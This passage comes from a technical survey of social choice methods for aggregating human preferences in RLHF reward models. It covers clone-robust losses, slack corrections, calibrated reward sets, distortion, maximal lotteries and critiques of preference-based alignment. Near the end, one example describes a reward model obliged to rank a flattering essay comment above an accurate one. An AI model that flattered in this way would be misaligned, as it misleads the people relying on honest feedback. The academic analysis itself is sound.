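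$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad|r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } z\in M.$$

The axiom requires that a clone score about the same as the original and that adding it change existing scores little. The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true win shares, because with sparse data even a clone can add information. The standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large scores, violates the axiom. Developers could merge exact copies before training, but that would not resolve how to treat answers that are merely similar.

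Their solution is to give answers in crowded regions less weight. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y\neq y'}w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $w(y)$ is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the data, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large scores. If the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at $(0.9,1)$ gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, so the other two lose little.

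The weighted fit ranks answers by their weighted win shares. In the example, suppose X and X′ each get half the weight of the other answers. Z's total drops back to 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.55 = 1.15, while X's total is 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.45, from Z, Y and X′ respectively. With unequal weights, the calculation must also count each answer as tying with itself, which adds 0.25 for X and 0.50 for Z. X leads again, 1.70 to 1.65, by the same margin as before the paraphrase.

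Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each person's valuation changes gradually with distance between answers. When the answers are evenly spread, the weights are equal and the method reduces to the standard fit.

Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to the developer's choice of embedding (the numerical representation of each answer), metric (the measure of distance between answers) and space of possible answers. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" might be close together in an embedding even though annotators judge them very differently, which would break the assumption of gradual change. The weights are also larger for isolated answers, so a single strange answer could have a large influence.

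### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small experiment in which a language model, gpt-4o-mini, both wrote the answers and played the annotators. The only prompt was "Describe Paris". The answers focused on romance, art or food, and the simulated population had three types:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
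|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The first covered romance, art and food, and the second added restaurants as an approximate clone of food. They trained neural networks on embeddings of the answers. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted loss, the averages for the three original topics were about the same in both datasets.

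The switch follows from the preferences in the table. If the simulated annotators follow their instructions, 70% prefer art to food but only 40% prefer romance to food, so adding food-like answers helps art more than romance. With three topics, the summed win shares are 1.1 for romance and 1.0 for art. Adding restaurants raises them to 1.5 for romance and 1.7 for art.

The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a neural network trained on text, even when each answer is used in only one comparison. But the researchers chose a population in which clones would matter and told the model which topic to write about. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might mix the topics, and that the study does not show how common harmful clones are in real datasets.

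### One annotator per comparison

The most direct defence of current practice concerns how developers collect labels. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it violates so many axioms. They answer that developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair of answers, since a second opinion would double the cost. They assume that each pair has exactly one annotator, that different pairs may have different annotators, and that the labels may contain cycles, even when they all come from one person.

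Every recorded win share is then 0 or 1, so the standard fit gives the Copeland ranking, as it does with majority labels. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires any answer that beats every other by majority to come first. It still fails Pareto optimality. If one annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit gives all three the same score, although every recorded vote on A and B favours A. Xiao and colleagues do not consider this serious, because no method can respect every label in a cycle.

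This defence is limited because only one person labels each pair, so that person's choice counts as the "majority". In the earlier five-voter example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but A beats each of the others by only three votes to two, while all five voters prefer B to C. If a voter drawn at random labels each pair independently, the labels match the majority ranking only $0.6\times0.6\times1=36\%$ of the time. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the recorded labels, which may not represent the population.

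The proof also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model shares parameters across thousands of prompts. If one annotator chooses the more detailed answer to one prompt and another chooses the briefer answer to a similar prompt, the two labels have much the same effect as a split vote on detail. The disagreement is still in the data even when each comparison has only one label, so the results of Ge and colleagues remain relevant.

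Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a product of cost constraints. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair fit to the majority label. When scores are free and every voter's ranking is complete, this satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. It also needs many more annotators and much more data, as they acknowledge. RLHF's success may also have a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues observe that RLHF has done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and on such tasks the choice of voting rule matters little.

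### Corrections for individual answers

Nasipuri and colleagues provide evidence from real people's rankings. They keep the linear reward model but add a correction, or slack, to each answer's score:

$$r(c)=\langle\theta,\phi(c)\rangle+\varepsilon_c.$$

Their basic method finds weights and corrections that order every unanimous pair and every majority pair correctly, while keeping the total correction as small as possible. If the majorities form a cycle, it drops enough majority pairs to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones. Unlike leximax Copeland, it always returns a result, and it needs only one linear program. In the earlier example with feature values 0, 1 and 2, no linear score can put the middle answer first, but with a weight of 1, a correction of 1.001 raises its score to 2.001, just above the best rival's.

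The corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so the linear part alone has to score any new answer. That part can be poor even when the total correction is as small as possible. In one example with four answers and one voter, the smallest corrections come with a weight that gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a weight of the opposite sign gets only two wrong. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes each pair that the linear part fails to separate properly, based on the size of the shortfall.

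Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 elections (2,000 statements) at a time and represented each statement with 768 features. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that the linear part ordered wrongly.

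| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Corrections with penalty | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The paper reports a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is the percentage-point drop from 17.51% to 1.39%. In relative terms, the penalised method removed about 92% of the violations.

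In the first row, a linear Bradley-Terry model contradicted about one in 45 unanimous votes by real people, which suggests that these failures also occur outside constructed examples. The other methods' results show that most of those errors were avoidable with the same features. Still, unanimity here means agreement among five people, and a linear model on fixed features is much simpler than the reward models that developers use. The comparison also favours the new methods, because the researchers counted violations on the same pairs that these methods were designed to order correctly. It doesn't show whether the learned weights rank new statements better, which matters more for training a language model.

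The papers that propose leximax Copeland, the clone-weighted loss and the slack method name no developer that uses these methods, and neither does the survey by Halpern and colleagues. Developers do use majority labels, but according to the survey, they do so because they regard the size of a majority as noise, rather than to satisfy an axiom.

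## Rival goals and rival voters

Majority labels omit the size of each majority. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train on the proportion of people who prefer each answer in a pair. They learn several reward functions, so that the share of functions scoring one answer above the other matches the share of people who prefer it. This preserves disagreement among people, whereas the other proposals from Procaccia's group aim to improve how votes are combined into one score.

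### Several reward functions instead of one

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A single reward function has to score one of them higher, so it reflects either the 70% or the 30%. Two functions with weights 0.7 and 0.3 can reproduce the split if the first scores A higher and the second scores B higher. In general, a set of functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1 predicts that the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

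$$\hat p(x,y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this prediction and the true share is at most $\varepsilon$, over prompts and pairs of answers drawn from the starting model. On the 70/30 pair, the best single function has an error of $0.3^2=0.09$, and the set of two has an error of 0.

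Developers would then train a separate language model on each function. They could show the user several answers, merge them into one statement, choose the model that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

A set containing each person's reward function would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody observes those functions, and the set would be as large as the population. For one prompt with $m$ answers, a theorem in geometry guarantees a perfectly calibrated set of at most $m(m-1)/2+1$ functions. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a set, even given the exact share for every pair. Such an algorithm could be used to determine which combinations of shares a population of consistent voters could produce, and that is enough to solve the classic hard problem of ordering the nodes of a network so that as few arrows as possible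 point backward.

Approximate calibration needs far fewer functions. Suppose we draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function the weight $1/k$. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y$ to $y'$, the share in the sample has variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average squared error over samples is then at most $1/(4k)$, and at least one sample does no worse than the average. About $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions are therefore enough for a squared error of $\varepsilon$, however large the population. For example, 25 functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or missing the true share by about 10 percentage points. The proof shows that such a set exists but gives no practical way to find it.

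A calibrated set could still contain a function that represents an extreme view. To limit such functions, Halpern and colleagues measure each function's disagreement, the chance that it orders a random pair differently from a random person. Let $\Phi$ be the lowest disagreement that any function can achieve. For any factor $b\ge2$, functions whose disagreement exceeds $b\Phi+(b+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$ carry at most $1/(b-1)$ of the weight, and developers can remove them while worsening calibration by only a limited amount. With $\Phi=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.0025$ and $b=5$, functions that disagree with people more than 55% of the time carry at most a quarter of the weight, and the calibration error after removing them is at most 0.09. The guarantee is weakest where people are most divided. If every pair splits 70/30, no function can disagree with people more than 70% of the time, but the threshold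 for the same $\varepsilon$ is at least 75%, so it excludes no functions.

### Training a calibrated set

In practice, the researchers build the set one reward model at a time. They fit the first model to the vote shares and each later model to the remaining error, which is the true share minus the set's current prediction. After fitting each later model, they recalculate all the weights. On the 70/30 pair, the first model scores A higher, so the set predicts 100% for A. The error of −30 points pushes the second model toward B.

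They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small open language model from Meta. People judged the answers in three of the datasets, but the ten "annotators" in PersonalLLM were reward models. The last column of the table shows the square of the average minority share, a lower bound on the average error of any single function.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Minimum error of one function |
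|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | about 0.14 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | about 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | about 0.07 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | about 0.03 |

On new prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six. This benchmark is easy to beat, however, because it treats a single function as predicting a 100/0 split on every pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70/30 split between answers A and B by scoring A about 0.85 higher. The experiment leaves out such predictions because training with a weak drift penalty pushes a language model almost entirely toward the higher-scoring answer, so the predicted 30% largely disappears from its output.

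The functions ranked answers differently, but many of the differences were in style. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five functions all favoured cautious answers that varied in emphasis and length.

Matching a population's preferences on every pair of answers also doesn't guarantee matching its first choices. Suppose half of the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so that every pair splits evenly. Two equally weighted functions that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B are perfectly calibrated, even though one puts B first and nobody in the population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover first choices from pairwise comparisons alone. They add that on highly contested topics, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than a calibrated set of opinions.

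Every function in a perfectly calibrated set respects unanimous preferences, since a single function on the wrong side would lower the predicted share below 100%. In this respect, calibration achieves what leximax Copeland was designed for. The 2024 axioms paper is about finding one ranking that everybody could accept as a compromise, whereas calibration leaves the compromise until somebody uses the models. A developer who wants to merge several answers into one still has to decide how much each should count.

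### Judging a rule by average utility

A utilitarian would ask how well off people are with the answers they get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves from comparisons alone. A distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the concept in a 2006 paper, so the utilitarian standard is partly Procaccia's own.

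In the model, each person has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$. A higher $\eta$ makes choices follow utilities more closely. At $\eta=1$, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 still chooses the worse one 27% of the time. At $\eta=10$, the person almost never does, but a utility gap of 1 produces nearly the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.5.

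If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. An example with $\eta=10$ shows why. Suppose 4.8% of people value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so every pair splits 50/50. The special answer's average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer, but the votes give no clue to which answer it is. With many answers, a guess will almost always miss it.

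Without the drift penalty, RLHF puts all the probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is then at least about $\eta$ and at most $D(\eta)^2$, which is of order $\eta^2$. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the optimal distortion, $D(\eta)$. It uses predicted pairwise preferences without first turning them into scores. Training becomes a game between two language models in which the model whose answer people prefer wins, and the goal is to find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

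### Maximal lotteries

For a single prompt with no drift penalty, that strategy is a maximal lottery, a random choice among candidates that no other random choice beats by majority on average. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. Every answer loses to another, so any fixed winner is open to a majority objection. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. Against A, it gains from C exactly what it loses from B:

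$$\tfrac{2}{7}\times0.10-\tfrac{1}{7}\times0.20=0.$$

The lottery also breaks even against B and C. The Borda totals are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C, so Borda chooses B, the answer the lottery is least likely to pick.

If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use this property to argue against RLHF in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Their example is about favourite colours, and its ballots match those in the earlier five-voter case.

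The proof of the welfare guarantee is short. An answer drawn from the maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the answer that has the highest average utility. Write $U$ for the lottery's average utility and $U^*$ for the best answer's. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and then flattens, so the lottery's win rate is at most

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(L\,U-\ell\,U^*),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

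Since the win rate is at least one half, $U^*/U$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D(\eta)$. The proof for Borda uses this kind of bound twice, so it gives $D(\eta)^2$.

In their survey, Halpern and colleagues accept that maximal lotteries are optimal in this sense, but point out that while exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, approximate clones can, however close they are to the original. The best rule by the welfare standard therefore fails one of the group's own axioms. Procaccia's side could also reply that axioms are for judging whether a particular result is defensible to the people who lost, and that worst-case average utility is a poor guide to that.

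### How badly RLHF can do

The most severe result is that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$ when there is a limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, most people value answer $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\eta$ and $b$ at 0, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which usually wins, but the minority's votes lift $b$'s score slightly above $a$'s. The starting model almost never produces $c$, and the limit keeps it from learning to. Training therefore moves it from $a$ to $b$, although $a$ has a far higher average utility. Nash learning keeps its guarantee for every starting model and every limit.

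The example relies on a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch and partly defend RLHF, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. They analyse a version with reward clipping, which keeps scores within fixed limits. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the defence refines the earlier result more than it disputes the framework.

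A model can also do well on average while serving one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model use different lotteries for different users. Their algorithm achieves the bound $D(\eta)$ for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group got about 78% of the utility that its best fixed lottery would have provided. That loss is real but far from catastrophic, though coffee is a mild test.

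### One comparison or two

Average utility ignores inequality. If one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, their averages are the same, although many people would choose the first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues ask how much developers must learn from each person to take such differences into account in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026). Three of them also worked on the axioms paper, so the new paper is partly the group's own response to the welfare critique.

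They assume that each person's utility is a linear score of an answer's features, with a weight vector of length 1, and that developers can find pairs of answers whose feature difference points in any direction. Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. Developers ask each person about a random direction, reverse the direction if the answer is no, and average the results. The average points in the same direction as the population's mean weight vector. Ranking answers by that vector also respects unanimity, as the sum of the voters' weights would have done in the earlier three-voter example.

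The result is compatible with the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues, who allow utilities of any form. But it gives every vector the same length, so it relies on the assumption that everyone counts equally, and comparisons alone cannot determine whether they do.

One comparison per person is not enough to show how utilities are spread across a population. Suppose half of one population wants only more detail and the other half only less, while half of a second population wants only more warmth and the other half only less. A very detailed answer sharply divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent, yet every comparison splits 50/50 in both.

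A second comparison separates the two cases. Suppose one question offers each person an answer that is much more detailed and slightly warmer, and the other offers one that is much more detailed and slightly colder. In the first population, each person makes the same choice both times, while in the second, each person's choice changes. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weight vectors, so developers can pursue any welfare goal that depends on it. One comparison is also enough if people respond only when their preference is strong. To use the two-comparison result, developers would have to record which comparisons came from the same person, and alignment datasets typically omit this.

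### Who votes, and on what

All these methods take the votes as given. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues agree that voting theory belongs in alignment, but also ask which people developers should consult, about what, and in what form. For a chatbot that advises families on care homes, a panel of paid annotators may include nobody who lives or works in one, and Leximax Copeland would still follow the majorities on that panel.

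Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They want collective decisions at every stage of development, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of data, model design and training goals. They also argue that people should decide democratically how much weight each affected group gets.

Procaccia's side has little reason to disagree. Halpern and colleagues say in their survey that a reward model must generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population, and the food-rescue project drew its voters from the people affected. They could also reply, though they do not spell this out, that a better electorate still needs a voting rule, since the theorems apply to a representative assembly just as they do to a hired panel.

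Hollender and Kraiczy propose treating written principles, rather than human raters, as the voters. They observe that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. If each of 100 raters independently prefers the better answer 95% of the time, they all agree on fewer than 1% of pairs, so a rule that protects unanimity would rarely apply. With only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer will often be better on all of them. A violation of Pareto optimality then means that the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

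This makes the axioms paper's theorem more relevant to practice, and its proof needs only two distinct voters, one with twice the weight of the other. But majority rule is harder to defend for principles than for people, because a developer could give harmlessness two votes instead of one by splitting it into "avoids violence" and "avoids insults".

### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton raise the most basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). They reject what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that alignment should aim to satisfy them. In their view, preferences leave out the reasons and concepts behind values, and some values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale ranks them. They propose aligning an AI system with normative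 standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate these standards.

The objection applies even to Pareto optimality, the least controversial axiom. Suppose every student who compares two comments on an essay prefers the flattering one to the accurate one. The axiom then requires the reward model to score the flattering comment higher, whether or not the students have good reasons for their preference, even though a good tutor would not flatter.

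Halpern and colleagues cite the paper in their survey but do not answer this objection. They could reply that negotiations can end in disagreement, and the participants then need a fair way to choose between the remaining proposals. Annotators could also judge which answer better meets the tutor's standard instead of which one they like, and the same voting rules could combine those judgments. This reply works only if people can rank the options. The theorems on linear social choice assume that each voter has a complete ranking derived from a single score, and a person who finds two values incommensurable may have no such ranking.
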